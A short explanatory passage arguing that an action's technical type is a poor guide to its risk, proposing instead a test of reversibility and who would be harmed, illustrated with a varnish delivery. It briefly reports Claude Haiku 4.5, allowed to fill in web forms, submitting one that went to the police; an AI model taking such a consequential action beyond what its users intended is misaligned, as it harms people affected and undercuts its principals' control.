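The technical type of an action is a poor guide to its risk too. Claude Haiku 4.5's instructions allowed it to fill in web forms in general, but one form went to the police. It is safer to ask whether somebody could undo the action and who would suffer if nobody did. By that test, a new delivery address is worth confirming by phone even for a £50 order, because the workshop won't get the varnish back once a stranger has signed for it.
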